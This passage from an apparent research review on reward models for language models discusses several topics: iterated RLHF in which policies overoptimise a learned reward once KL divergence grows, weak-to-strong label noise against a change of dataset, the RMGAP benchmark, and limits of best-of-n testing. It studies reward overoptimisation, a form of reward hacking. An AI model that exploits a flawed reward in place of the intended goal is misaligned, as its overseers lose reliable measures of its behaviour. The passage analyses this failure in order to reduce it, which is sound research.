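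Keeping the old comparisons, which the 2017 Atari experiments discarded, clearly did no harm. After a single round, the true reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive with all three kinds of dataset.

The policy's starting point also mattered. The most reliable method reset the policy to the original fine-tuned model at the start of every round. When the policy instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous round's starting and final weights led to steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover.

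A policy that continues training from the previous round keeps the bad behaviour it learned there, and its outputs are less random, so it explores less. A better reward model may then not be enough, because the policy rarely produces the outputs that the new model would score higher. Restarting from the original model avoids this problem but discards what the policy had learned.

Iteration reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, and most of the gains came in the first three rounds. In every round, the learned and true rewards diverged again once the policy produced responses unlike those in the latest dataset.

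### Changing the labels or the dataset

Few studies change the quality of the preference data while keeping everything else the same. Aouad and colleagues did this for label noise by replacing perfect labels with random ones drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They kept the starting weights, the order of the comparisons and the test responses the same. The highest true reward still grew roughly as √(ln M), although the fit for the smallest model fell from 99.2% to 95.1%. They suggest that with noisy labels, the reward follows the predicted curve only once there are enough comparisons for the errors to average out.

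*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares the harm from poor labels with the harm from using the wrong dataset. It studies weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. This imitates a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The small models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the large ones 8 billion.

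They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested every reward model on the other datasets in its category. These are the results for Llama models trained on the helpfulness datasets with the original labels:

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
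| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

In each column, the model trained on that dataset scores highest, and the models trained on other datasets score 4 to 12 points lower. All three datasets are meant to measure helpfulness, and the base model was the same throughout. But the datasets differ in their prompts, response lengths and labelling rules, and Anthropic Helpful is more than six times the size of HelpSteer3, so we can't tell from the table which difference matters most.

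Three models' scores on Anthropic Helpful show how much harm came from the weak labels and how much from the change of dataset. A model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself scored 72.6%. A model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 61.0% with the original labels and 54.4% with the small model's labels. The change of dataset therefore lowered the score by 11.7 points, and the weak labels lowered it by another 6.6. Averaged over all the tests on other datasets, the change of dataset lowered scores by 5.2 points. The weak labels lowered them by 1.2 points with ordinary training and by between 0.2 and 2.8 points with the other methods.

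This is good evidence that, at these error rates, the choice of prompts and responses matters more than the quality of the labels. It also agrees with the theory that more or better labels can't make up for missing coverage.

Le and colleagues also tried to preserve what the large model had learned in pretraining. Their method penalises changes in its internal representation of each response. With HelpSteer3 as the training data, the Llama models beat the small model that had labelled the data by these margins, in percentage points:

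| Method | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Fewer trainable parameters | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Early stopping | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalty on changes to weights | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Penalty on changes to representations | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Every restriction helped, which suggests that ordinary training had damaged something useful. But a strong penalty did worse than a weak one, since the model has to change somewhat to learn the preferences.

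Training on one dataset with this method can't replace training on another. A large Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with the penalty was 2.6 points less accurate on Anthropic Helpful than its small teacher. Even with the original labels, the large model scored 58.4% on the same test and the teacher scored 59.4%. A larger base model therefore doesn't always transfer better.

### When the right answer depends on the request

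People also want different things from the same task. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which no response is best for everyone. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to one task that differ in style, for instance in formality, length or technical detail, and four prompts that each describe a situation suited to a different response. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery fits one prompt, while a chatty explanation fits one about a safety workshop for teenagers. Two paraphrases of every prompt test whether the reward model's ranking is stable.

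A reward model that always prefers the same response would choose correctly 25% of the time. The best of the 24 models tested reached 49.27%:

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four chosen | Same ranking for all paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B base | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |

The first model is a general language model prompted to rank the responses, not a trained reward model. A trained reward model about one-thirtieth of its size did almost as well and was far more consistent, so scale alone evidently doesn't solve this problem.

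To choose the best of four responses, a reward model must rank it above the other three. If mistakes on those three pairs were independent, 70% accuracy per pair would give 34% accuracy on the full choice. The actual accuracy is 49%, which means that mistakes cluster on certain prompts.

Some of the models Zhou and Li compared differ in only one main respect. Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly with a Qwen base and 68.0% with a Llama base of the same size. An earlier Skywork model with the Llama base, trained before the developers scaled up their preference data, ranked 64.7% correctly. This suggests that the data mattered at least as much as the base, although other training details may have changed between versions.

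Results on the benchmark also favor explicit rewards. Of two Tulu 3 models built on the same Llama base, the one with a reward head ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, against 55.4% for the one trained with DPO. Language models wrote all the responses and the tailored prompts, so these rankings might differ for human-written text.

*RMGAP* states each preference in the prompt. A reward model could instead infer it from a few of the person's earlier choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer can't always infer a new person's preference correctly this way, even with unlimited examples.

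Suppose one person's preference has strength 1 and another's has strength 3, so they choose their favourite 73% and 95% of the time, respectively. Counting favourites as +1 and other choices as −1, their average choices are 0.46 and 0.91. The transformer can only multiply such averages by a fixed number. Multiplying by 2.16 gives the correct strength for the first person but only 1.96 for the second, so the transformer predicts that the second person will choose their favourite 88% of the time instead of 95%.

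Sun and colleagues present this as a fundamental limit of binary comparisons and show that response times can remove it, since people decide faster when their preference is strong. But the proof covers only a transformer with a single simplified layer. The two people in the example make different choices, so a more flexible network could in principle recover both strengths.

### Fresh policies on frozen rewards

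Of the seven studies above with the most detailed experiments on reward models, three trained policies on a frozen reward: Gao and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. The other four, which include all the main comparisons between explicit and implicit rewards and between datasets, relied on ranking accuracy or on choosing among existing responses. In robotics, some bad rewards had high ranking accuracy, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about trained policies.

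Best-of-n sampling is a stricter test of a reward model than accuracy because it tends to select responses that the model overrates. But it can only select from responses the starting model already writes. A response with a probability of one in a million has less than a 1% chance of appearing among 8,192 samples, while reinforcement learning can make the same response common. Le and colleagues ran a best-of-n test with only four candidates, in which their penalty on representation changes improved the choice by 2.2 points over ordinary training.

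Even the studies that trained policies used an easier test than the HalfCheetah one, because every policy started from a competent model instead of random weights. At most, these studies reused one reward model to train policies of several sizes. A harder test would freeze a reward model trained on one family of language models and use it to train a policy from another family, whose typical mistakes the labeller had never seen.
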